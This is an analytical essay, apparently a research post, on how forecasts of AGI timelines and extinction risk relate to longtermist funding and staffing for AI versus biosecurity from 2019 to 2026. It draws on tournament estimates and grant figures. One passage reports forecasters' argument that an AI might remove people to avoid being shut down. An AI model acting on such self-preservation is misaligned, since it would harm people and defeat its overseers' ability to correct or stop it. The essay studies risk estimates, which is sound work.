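The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about AI and pandemic risks in the same terms, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For engineered pathogens, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports medians of 1% among biorisk experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. The organisers kept the questions about extinction from pathogens out of the team discussions because they feared participants would work out dangerous details. They asked these questions in surveys before and after the tournament instead, and only seven biorisk experts answered the later one. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters lowered their estimate for engineered pathogens about tenfold, and the biorisk experts raised theirs slightly.

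Older estimates and those from Metaculus put these in context. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed risk researchers in 2008, long before timelines shortened. The pandemic column below includes natural pathogens in every row except Ord's, where they would add almost nothing.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Pandemics | AI ÷ pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2.05% | 2.4 |
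| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 3 |
| Metaculus | Population falls by over 95% by 2100 | 1.9% | 0.17% | 11 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 3 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 32 |

The estimated risk of extinction is higher for AI than for pathogens in every row, including the one from 2008. The superforecasters expected AGI later than the other groups and thought extinction from AI less likely, yet their estimates have the highest ratio of AI risk to pathogen risk. This is because they thought it very unlikely that AI would kill nearly everybody, but almost impossible that a disease would. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, their estimates were much closer, at 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for all pathogens. So the comparison depends heavily on how much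 worse extinction is than a catastrophe that most people survive, and that judgment doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

The formula can also be applied to both groups, using the survey after the tournament. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The AI experts gave 20% and 6%. Among the same respondents, the overall estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, about a ninefold gap. That matches the product of the two differences, since the experts' chance of AGI was about 1.5 times as high and their conditional risk 6 times as high. The conditional question covered extinction from any cause, and medians need not multiply exactly, but most of the disagreement was clearly about how dangerous AGI would be rather than when it would arrive.

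Forecasters who gave low estimates of the risk from AI stressed how hard it would be to kill people in the Sahara or in remote tribes, whom an AI would have little reason to hunt down. Those who gave high estimates answered that an AI might use up resources that people need to survive, or remove people to avoid being shut down, and that it would have to succeed only once. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the discussions changed neither side's views much. Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk.

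### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The newest comparable figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute's standing panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under each of two scenarios for progress to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

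| Median expert: AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert attributed two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one.

These figures do not suggest that experts as a group have come to see AI as more dangerous. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The 2026 experts gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress. The 2026 panel is broader than the group of 30 AI experts who answered in 2022, so the lower figure does not show that experts now see AI as less dangerous either.

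People closer to the AI safety community give higher estimates of the risk. In the survey of forecasters that Epoch AI described, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes if it were developed. In 2023, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance. Short timelines and high estimates of conditional risk are both common among the forecasters, so it is hard to tell which led them to act.

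### How an earlier date changes the danger

The formula assumes that conditional risk is the same whenever AGI arrives. If less time to prepare makes AGI more dangerous, an earlier date raises both factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conditional risk is 15% for AGI that arrives by 2036 and 7% for AGI that arrives later. Hold the chance of arrival by 2100 at 78%, the value from Cotra's 2020 model. Her 2020 dates give a 15% chance of arrival by 2036, so the risk over the century is 0.15 × 15% + 0.63 × 7%, or 6.7%. Her 2022 dates raise that chance to 35%, so the risk becomes 0.35 × 15% + 0.43 × 7%, or 8.3%. The average conditional risk rises from 8.5% to 10.6%, although the assumed danger of AGI at any given date is unchanged. Shorter timelines cause this increase, even though it looks like a changed estimate of the danger.

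The 2026 panel's answers suggest that experts reason this way. A month earlier, the panel had put the chance of AGI this century at 80%. If speed affected only when AGI arrived, rapid progress could raise the risk by 2100 by at most a quarter, by increasing that chance to 100%. Even if slow progress up to 2030 cut the chance to 50%, rapid progress would only double the risk. The experts' risk estimates for rapid and slow progress differ fivefold. Part of the difference may come from the greater abilities that the rapid scenario describes, but forecasters with high and low estimates both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would first prompt governments to act.

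AI researchers in general are less convinced that faster progress is bad. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a rate slower than the current one, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Optimism also depends on AI's expected benefits, so the answers don't measure perceived risk alone.

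AGI arriving early can also lower conditional risk. Carlsmith points out that timelines affect how much researchers can learn about dangerous systems from present-day ones. If AGI grows out of the language models of the 2020s, researchers can study its close relatives now, and today's safety work is less likely to be wasted. These models also changed some people's views of the danger itself, including Ord's view of how an AI could learn human values. GPT-4 could therefore both shorten a person's timeline and lower their estimate of conditional risk. An overall estimate that stays at 5% or 1 in 10 may be the result of two changes that cancelled out.

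If AGI is expected sooner, the estimated chance that its arrival leads to extinction by a fixed date also goes up, even if AGI is no more dangerous. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, but 3% by 2200, because a catastrophe may take decades to follow. If AGI arrives in 2035 instead of 2065, there are 65 years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could happen, instead of 35.

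The two factors must also refer to the same event, and forecasters have sometimes redefined it. Cotra's most important reason for her earlier dates was that AI might be transformative once it could automate most AI research. A conditional risk estimated for an AI that does nearly all remote work may not apply to this narrower system. The risk could be lower because the system can do less, or higher because an AI that speeds up its own development may leave people less time to react. The worked example multiplies the new probability of arrival by the old conditional risk, which assumes that these effects cancel out.

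Finally, pandemic risk also changes when AI arrives sooner. In a study whose results the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2025, 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters judged that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The study was about epidemics, most of which would not come close to ending civilisation. But if the risk of an existential pandemic rose by the same factor, the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk by 2036 would fall from 6.5 to between 1.3 and 3.3.

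## Where longtermist money and people went, 2019 to 2026

If shorter timelines alone had driven longtermist funding, AI funding would have grown relative to biosecurity funding as forecast dates came closer, especially in 2022 and 2023. The record only partly fits this prediction. In 2019, longtermist funders, chiefly Open Philanthropy, spent about as much on biosecurity as on AI. In 2024, Open Philanthropy committed more than five times as much to AI as to biosecurity. But the largest dollar increases came in 2025 and 2026, and biosecurity funding also rose then.

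### The largest funder's record

Three kinds of count cover the period, and their totals are not comparable. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates spending in 2019 by effective altruism, the wider movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Because Open Philanthropy's grants are large and irregular, 80,000 Hours averaged them over 2017 to 2019, then added rough guesses for other donors. It made the estimate in early 2020, before GPT-3, and warned that the figures were extremely rough.

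The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Open Philanthropy's public grants database, which is easy to misread. *Historical EA funding data* (Maule 2022) adds up grants from this database and other public records. A reader then split the longtermist grants of early 2022 by cause and counted $14.4 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity and only $1.8 million for AI. Maule replied that some grants carry two labels and the downloadable file keeps only one. One AI grant of more than $13 million appeared there only under "Longtermism", so the AI total was at least $15 million, and it would be $28 million if every grant labeled "Longtermism" went to AI.

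Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the funder's own totals from 2024 onward for money committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and supporting people who want to enter the field).

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI ÷ biosecurity | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 | 80,000 Hours: all donors, mostly a 2017–19 average |
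| 2022, to about June | $15–28 million | $14 million | 1.0–1.9 | Grants database, from comments on Maule |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | – | Grants database, AI safety only |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 | Coefficient Giving: commitments |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 | Coefficient Giving: commitments |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected for the year | over $150 million by autumn | about 4.5–6 for the full year | Coefficient Giving: commitments |

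Maule's tally for 2020 and 2021 combines AI and biosecurity in one category, so it gives no ratio for those years. The 2026 ratio is a projection. Dividing $1 billion by $150 million gives 6.7, but that compares a full year of AI grants with only part of a year of biosecurity grants. At the same pace, biosecurity grants would reach between $170 million and $225 million by the end of December.

Since 2024, commitments to AI and biosecurity have grown almost in step. AI commitments doubled in 2025 and were on course to nearly triple in 2026. Biosecurity commitments also doubled in 2025, then more than doubled again before the end of 2026. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $416 million to the two causes together, the amount 80,000 Hours estimated the whole movement had spent on all causes in 2019. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

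The change from 2023 to 2024 is much harder to interpret, because much of the apparent near-quadrupling of AI funding probably comes from the change of series. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving to technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024, which happens to equal the database count for all AI safety in 2023. The two figures measure different things, so the match doesn't show that AI funding stayed flat. Funding for technical research then rose to $157 million in 2025, while the rest of the AI total rose from about $122 million to $194 million, so technical research accounted for about three-fifths of that year's increase.

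The ratio of AI to biosecurity also depends on what counts as AI. 80,000 Hours listed movement-building separately from AI, whereas Coefficient Giving's AI totals include field-building. Counting only technical research gives a ratio of 1.5 in 2024 and 2.4 in 2025, but that is too narrow, because the 2019 figure for AI also covered policy work. A like-for-like ratio for 2024 would be between 1.5 and 5.6, so AI did pull ahead of biosecurity after 2019, but perhaps by much less than the table suggests.

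### What a year's total leaves out

Open Philanthropy often commits several years of money at once, and a list of commitments counts all of it in the first year. In 2021, for example, it gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million over five years. Its grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems. Those two grants add about $138 million to a single year's commitments, although the grantees would spend only about $58 million a year. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made against global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so this effect is probably larger in 2026 than in any earlier year.

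Late reporting distorts the public database in the opposite direction, because grants appear there months after the funder makes them. By one estimate, in late 2025 the database was missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's spending on catastrophic risks for that year. Maule corrected for the same delay in 2022 by scaling up the grants dated January to June, assuming that those months would account for 49% of the year's money, as they had in the past. Some grants never appear at all, because the funder chooses not to publish them.

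The database also generally omits money that Open Philanthropy advises other donors to give. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture for this reason. In 2025 the money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled to over $200 million, about a fifth of everything the organisation directed. Many of these donors already have a cause in mind, and Berger wrote that the division of grants reflected his leadership's own recommendations less than it used to. AI's share can therefore rise because new donors care about AI, even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has changed their view of how AI compares with pandemics.

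### Growth without cuts

Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, which implies a total of roughly $650 million in 2024. AI's share rose from about 26% to 35%, and biosecurity's from under 5% to about 6.5%. Funding for everything else grew by about a quarter in dollars, though its share fell, so AI's larger share came out of growth in the total budget. These shares are approximate, since the totals for "directed" and "committed" money may not cover the same grants. In 2026 the organisation said it was also greatly increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare.

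This pattern was far from universal. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), produced for Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective causes, covers more than 70 organisations that raise or direct such money. Moore estimated that global catastrophic risks received about 30% of the money in 2025, up from about 20% in 2024. Coefficient Giving accounted for the whole rise, and without it the share fell from about 20% to 10%. Moore's estimates are rough, and he had no good figures for some funders that specialise in AI, so the fall among the other organisations may be smaller than it looks.

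### Other longtermist funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a larger share of its money to AI than Coefficient Giving does. Its 2025 round allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations. An analyst who classified the recipients from their websites estimated that about $29.4 million (86%) went to AI and $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity. He could only set upper and lower limits for organisations that work in several areas, but his lowest estimate for AI was still $28.2 million. He thought that earlier rounds had been more varied, with more for nuclear risk and general resilience to disasters. He had also seen many grantees turn to AI in the previous year or two, so the fund's money can move to AI even when it supports the same organisations.

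In the first months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave about $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI, according to the breakdown under Maule's post. Another count, which ran until August, put its AI grants at $32 million. When FTX went bankrupt that November, many recipients of recent grants had to return the money, so some of it never funded the intended work. Adding the Future Fund's grants to Open Philanthropy's for early 2022 gives $35 million to $48 million for AI and about $44 million for biosecurity, so the two causes were still roughly level, as they had been in 2019.

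The collapse therefore reduced total longtermist funding and raised AI's share of it. It removed a funder that had spent at least as much on biosecurity as on AI, and the remaining funders favoured AI. AI's share would have risen even if none of them had changed their forecasts.

Newer sources have added to the money for AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. At the pace of its first half of 2026, it would direct about $350 million that year. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss foundation, gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. Each of these figures comes from a few public statements.

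### What leaders and members wanted

In surveys in 2019 and 2020, leaders of effective altruist organisations said how they would ideally divide the movement's money and labour. On average, their 2020 answers gave 28% to AI and 9% to biosecurity, while 80,000 Hours put the actual shares at 13% and 8%. So leaders already wanted to more than double AI's share and keep biosecurity's about the same. The 2020 survey drew more heavily on longtermist organisations, which may have raised the figure for AI, but 80,000 Hours found the results very similar to those of 2019. At least part of the later shift toward AI therefore put into practice a preference that leaders held before GPT-3 and before any of the forecasts fell.

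Ordinary members' priorities changed more slowly. In the EA Survey, members rate causes on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. In 2015 global health was far ahead. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* ranked global poverty first, AI third and biosecurity fifth, behind climate change. In 2020, the first year of COVID-19, the share of respondents who called biosecurity the top cause rose only from 4% to 6%.

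The next survey ran in November and December 2022, as FTX collapsed and ChatGPT appeared. *EA Survey* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) found global poverty and AI risk at the top, with biosecurity close behind. AI came first among the most engaged respondents. Its average rating had climbed steadily since 2019, and biosecurity's had risen sharply since 2020. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss) reported that AI had caught up with global health by 2024. Thirty-five percent of respondents called AI the top priority, compared with 15% for biosecurity, whose rating had fallen since 2022.

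Members came to favour AI over biosecurity after the forecasts fell, but the change was modest. Some of it may be due to a change in who answered. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 but only about 1,850 in 2024, and those who had left may have cared less about AI.

Over those two years, agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. One reader of the 2024 results suggested that AI could still rise as a priority because people who expect dangerous AI within ten years don't need to care about distant generations to worry about it. Moss replied that respondents who rated AI highly still gave almost twice as large a share to longtermist causes as others did. AI's supporters were therefore probably not mostly people with no interest in the long term, though shorter timelines may have won over some supporters.

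Members also wanted a more even split than the largest funder chose. In a follow-up survey between December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 people said how they would divide the movement's resources among causes. On average they allocated 23.2% to AI and 16% to all other existential risks, including pandemics and nuclear war, or about 1.5 times as much to AI. In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed 5.6 times as much to AI as to biosecurity alone.

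### Who works on what

People moved toward AI well before money did. In the 2019 EA Survey, 18% of the most engaged respondents said they worked on AI and 4% on biosecurity, after adjusting for people who named several causes. 80,000 Hours scaled this up to about 430 people in AI and 96 in biosecurity, or 4.5 to 1. The two causes received equal money that year, so AI had much less funding per person. The 2024 funding ratio resembles the 2019 ratio of people. Funders can only support a field that has people to hire, so money may have followed workers who chose AI before the forecasts changed.

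In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from his earlier estimates of about 300 and 100 for 2022. He listed organisations, judged the size of each from its website, staff profiles and publications, and fitted growth curves to the results. The number of technical staff started to grow rapidly around 2020, and growth in non-technical work sped up around 2023.

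These totals overstate the growth, partly because the 2025 list includes organisations that the earlier one left out. The growth rates that McAleese fitted, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, imply a doubling in three years, whereas the raw totals nearly triple. But the fitted rates understate the growth, because McAleese assumed that each organisation had always had its present size, which makes the early years look too large. A commenter who had been in the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did such research then, compared with about 50 in the model.

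The total may still be too low. Another commenter noticed that every revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the current count could be missing a third to a half of the people. Staff at AI companies are especially hard to count. The list has 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, but a reader put the number above 40.

The list also includes people whose jobs don't reflect a longtermist choice. About 135 of the 1,100 work at the British AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which governments set up after 2022. They account for nearly a fifth of the increase since 2022. Governments pay them, and their hiring reflects political interest in AI after ChatGPT more than any decision by longtermist funders or career advisers. A count of AI safety workers also can't show whether the number of people in biosecurity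 fell, rose or stayed the same.

### The money and the forecasts side by side

The median on the strict Metaculus question moved about 25 years earlier between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Longtermist funding did not rise sharply in response. The largest new funder disappeared halfway through that period, and in one tally of public grants, longtermist funding was 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, though the tally relied on databases that omit some grants. Berger later judged that Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical AI safety funding too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff.

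In 2025 the strict median moved about three years later, while Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI. In March 2026, its chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time before it can grant much money. By the autumn the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion. It had begun to speed up its grantmaking in the spring, before the strict median fell again in the second half of the year, so that fall cannot have prompted the speed-up.

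Forecasts could have caused a rise in spending two or three years later, since a funder needs staff and promising grantees before it can spend much more. But the delay makes their effect hard to separate from that of other changes in the meantime, including the growth of the field and the arrival of new donors.

The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding follows the forecasts more closely than the totals do. The two causes were about level in early 2022, when the strict median was still in the 2050s. By 2024 the median was in the early 2030s, and AI received several times as much as biosecurity. Since then, the median has moved by only a few years, and the ratio has stayed near five. Urgency from shorter timelines would produce this pattern, but so would the loss of FTX's biosecurity money, together with leaders getting the split they had wanted in 2019. The evidence is also weakest between 2022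 and 2024, when the ratio changed, because the figures switch in that period from the public database to the funder's own totals.

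## What decision-makers said, and how much urgency explains

AI funding pulled ahead of biosecurity funding between 2022 and 2024, but the grant figures cannot show why. Several decision-makers publicly cited shorter timelines as a reason. Nearly all of them also cited another reason, and from 2022 to 2026 they kept saying they had too few staff to spend as much on AI as they already wanted to.

### Why Cotra's new dates moved little money

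Cotra, who managed Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety research until 2024, wrote at the end of her August 2022 forecast that it should in theory move money from areas such as biorisk to AI, but that this "doesn't in fact bind us". Open Philanthropy would have liked to spend more on AI even under the longer timelines she forecast in 2020, but it was limited more by a lack of people to find and assess grants than by a lack of money. Suppose a team can assess $20 million of AI grants a year but would like to make $40 million. If a new forecast raised that target to $80 million, the team would still make only $20 million of grants a year until it hired more people.

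Cotra expected the forecast to affect recruitment most. She planned to be "less sheepish" about expressing urgency when she tried to persuade people to work on AI safety or policy. That could raise spending a few years later, once the recruits had projects to fund. She was less sure that shifts within her range of dates mattered much for other decisions, and her own career since 2020 already looked about as good under the new dates, or better. One reader thought the update mattered more for choices within AI safety. If AI automates AI research first, he argued, researchers should first make sure that those systems are honest.

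Her account deserves a good deal of weight, because a forecaster has little reason to play down the importance of her own forecast.

### The Future Fund's prize

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published the probabilities behind its interest in AI and offered money to anyone who could change them. The fund called AI one of its top funding priorities and said that finding a serious mistake would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. Nick Beckstead, then at the fund, supplied the numbers and noted that his colleagues might not share them. He defined AGI as AI that can fully substitute for human labour, meaning that for any job a person can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less. He also counted AI that transformed the world as profoundly.

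| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

An argument that moved a probability to one of the thresholds would earn $500,000, and the largest prizes were worth $1.5 million. The Future Fund described the thresholds as changes that would significantly alter its thinking about AI.

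The thresholds give the date and the danger almost the same weight. Beckstead's figures, a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 15% risk from loss of control if AGI is developed, together put the risk by 2043 at 3%. Raising the chance of AGI by 2043 to its upper threshold makes that 6.75%, and raising the conditional risk to its upper threshold makes it 7%. The lower thresholds give 1.5% and 1.4%. For this funder, a change in either factor was big enough to matter if it roughly doubled or halved the near-term risk. Cotra's estimate for 2036 rose by a similar proportion, from 15% to 35%.

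The announcement mentioned her update, but Beckstead did not adopt her dates. Her August forecast implies a little over a 50% chance by 2043, and he kept his at 20%. Part of the gap comes from her lower bar for transformative AI. He put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 60% and assumed that the yearly chance would fall gradually to half its starting level by then. That means about 1% a year at the start, which gives 20% by 2043. So the largest new longtermist funder of 2022 ranked AI near the top even though Beckstead thought AGI was probably at least two decades away. It was also giving at least as much to biosecurity.

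Readers noticed that the prize left out much of what decides a budget. One pointed out that nobody could win by arguing, even correctly, that another cause was more important than AI. The same reader said that a tenfold change in the expected cost of making AI safe would alter the value of AI grants as much as a tenfold change in the danger, and would probably be easier to argue for. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly. We can therefore learn from the thresholds what would have changed the fund's view of AI, but much less about how it would have divided money between AI and pandemics.

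FTX's bankruptcy ended the contest before its deadline. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes and separate questions on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the risk if AGI were developed. One of the $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin and two co-authors, who argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. The funder was therefore willing to pay for arguments that AGI was further off or less dangerous than it thought, but it still went on to expand its AI grants.

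### Karnofsky's leave and Moskovitz's reply

Early in 2023 Karnofsky announced that he would take leave from Open Philanthropy in March to explore working directly on AI safety. The first reason he gave was that he was very concerned transformative AI could arrive soon, "possibly even within the decade". He did not think this was more than 50% likely, but it was still too likely for his comfort. He wanted to start with safety standards, meaning documented commitments by AI companies not to build or deploy systems that a systematic evaluation had found too risky.

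His second reason, unrelated to AI, was that he had always hoped to help build several organisations rather than run one indefinitely. He, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him, and they had been preparing this step for more than a year. The plan to hand over therefore came before most of the fall in forecasts, and the shorter timelines probably had more effect on what he did next than on his decision to leave the role. In the summer of 2023 Open Philanthropy announced that he would stay on as director of AI strategy, working only on AI, while Berger became sole chief executive.

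A reader worried that longtermist giving would shrink under Berger, who had overseen the work on global health and animal welfare. Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money, replied that he expected it to grow. He thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding work on existential risk "even without longtermism math", because the Future Fund was gone and his own AI timelines had shortened over about five years. He added that the organisation had not spent its full theoretical budget the year before.

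This is the most direct statement from anyone who could authorise the spending, and it gives timelines a real role. But it concerns existential risk as a whole, and the Future Fund left a gap in pandemic prevention as well as AI, so only the remark about timelines favours AI over biosecurity. The five years go back to about 2018, before GPT-3, which suggests a gradual change of mind rather than a reaction to the releases of 2022.

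Moskovitz's phrase "without longtermism math" also recalls the point that people who expect dangerous AI soon can worry about it without caring about distant generations. Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" in 2023, similarly explaining that AI and pandemics are not only long-term problems. Shorter timelines may therefore have made people who had never accepted longtermism more willing to support work on AI risk.

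### Open Philanthropy's review after the FTX collapse

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began an internal review to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on how to divide their money between global catastrophic risks and global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy concluded that extra money should go to catastrophic risks if good enough grants were available, and aimed to roughly double that spending over the next few years. Berger (2024) explained why in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*.

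- Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half in 2022, though they later recovered half of the loss. With less money, a funder must set a higher bar for grants. Health grants mostly sat close to the bar, so raising it ruled out many of them. Grants on catastrophic risks varied much more, and the best were far above it.
- Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut the expected future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half.
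- AI had become prominent. Governments were writing laws and setting up safety institutes, so there was more that grantees could achieve, while few other philanthropists had moved in. Berger himself had also come to expect "more transformative outcomes from AI" than before, though some of his colleagues had already assumed rapid progress.

Berger applied a rule of thumb to the loss of the Future Fund. Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data, it assumes that returns are logarithmic, so if total funding falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. By this rule, the collapse more than doubled the estimated value of additional grants. Under Cotra's new dates, the AI risk by 2036 is 2.3 times as high, so losing one donor mattered about as much to Open Philanthropy's estimates as the change in its best-known forecast.

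But the same rule applies to biosecurity. The Future Fund had spent at least as much on biosecurity as on AI, so its disappearance should have pulled Open Philanthropy towards both. That helps explain why Open Philanthropy gave more to catastrophic risks in general, but not why its grants moved so far towards AI. Berger's review compared health with catastrophic risks and did not compare AI with pandemics.

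The shortage Cotra described had meanwhile got worse. Between 2019 and 2022, Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled. The 2023 expansion was mostly in hiring, and grants did not yet increase much. Berger also estimated that the pool of projects good enough to fund had been growing by around 50% a year as more people joined the field. That growth alone would have roughly doubled possible spending every 21 months, even if nobody's timelines had changed.

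A year later, in March 2025, Berger said that disappointment with the results of earlier technical AI safety grants was another reason such grants had grown too slowly. He thought that he and his colleagues had been slow to see how progress in AI was making this research more useful. He also described it as an open question whether shorter timelines meant that Open Philanthropy should advise Good Ventures to spend much faster. The Metaculus dates had stopped getting earlier two years before, so a funder whose budget simply followed the forecasts would have answered that question sooner.

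### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

The clearest case of urgency came two weeks later. On March 20, 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the charity would direct its new effort to helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. 80,000 Hours had put AI at the top of its list of problems since 2016, and many of its staff already thought it the most important. But the staff had since come to see AGI by 2030 as plausible and to think that AI deserved a larger share of the charity's effort.

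80,000 Hours' other reasons followed largely from how soon it expected AGI. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) describes a "window of opportunity" to influence AGI before laws and norms settle, and argues that the charity could help more people use it. The staff also cited how little work others had done on the risks. They considered the risks significant, but did not suggest that AGI looked more dangerous than it had in 2016.

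The change affected other causes unevenly, because only some of the work on them took staff time away from AI. 80,000 Hours would keep listing biosecurity jobs on its job board, with a higher bar, since this took little away from listing AI jobs. But it planned to produce almost no new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI, because writers could spend that time on AI. Its podcast had covered a wide range of subjects, so the podcast had to change more than its career advising, which had already favoured people interested in AI. The charity would still cover pandemics where AI makes them more likely, and it invited others to set up a separate careers service for biosecurity and nuclear risk.

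One critic, starting from the same short timeline, replied that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs biosecurity and nuclear experts to be doing their best work now, and a careers organisation that drops them makes that harder. A staff member agreed that this work was still very important, but thought the charity would do the most good by spending its next hours on AI. The staff member also complained that the website did not convey the urgency that staff felt.

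An increase in money or staff cannot explain the decision, because 80,000 Hours was reallocating the time of people it already employed. It has grown since, and its *Half-year update* reports a staff of 50 and a new edition of its career guide with two added chapters on AI. Nor did AI move up its ranking of causes. In a later review, 80,000 Hours described the change as "focusing harder on AGI as our top cause area". Even so, the decision came about two years after the Metaculus crowd forecast for AGI had settled on the early 2030s, so the charity either distrusted that forecast or took a long time to act on it.

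### Coefficient Giving's reasons in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's steepest increases came later, and it gave a different reason for each stage. Its technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025. In his March 2026 letter, Berger attributed this mainly to tractability. More capable AI systems had made it possible to test safety ideas by experiment, so the field was now short of money and people rather than useful lines of research. Progress in AI had caused this change, but not through shorter timelines, because researchers can run better experiments on more capable models however far away AGI is.

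In the letter, Berger also describes changing his mind about the pace of AI progress. He at first doubted that AI was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, and he began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow. By early 2026 he was struck that people with short timelines had predicted events better than he had. Coefficient Giving had set up a team under Claire Zabel to plan for transformative AI within a few years, but was still spreading its grants across many possible futures.

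By the autumn, timelines had become central. The head of the AI and biosecurity grants argued for spending more and faster because many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, perhaps within a few years. The head shared that view, citing AI systems that write software with little supervision, AI companies' revenue and daily experience with the tools. But the head also thought that most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI was far off, which implies that timelines affected how fast the work was done more than which work was chosen.

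The other reason was that Coefficient Giving expected new donors to enter the field. New organisations need time to hire and make plans, so it wanted to build up the field before those donors arrived. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites one estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic wealth, which Berger thought could mean about $40 billion of giving a year. Expecting this money raises the value of acting early even for somebody whose AI timeline has not changed.

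The same expectation loosened budgets for causes unrelated to AI. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's health recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, citing the philanthropy it expected in future. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* (2026) notes that the funder had halved its bar for grants, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000. Good Ventures also had its own reason to spend more, because Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. Tuna wrote for Stanford PACS (2026), a centre for the study of philanthropy, that they were approaching the rate of giving this requires.

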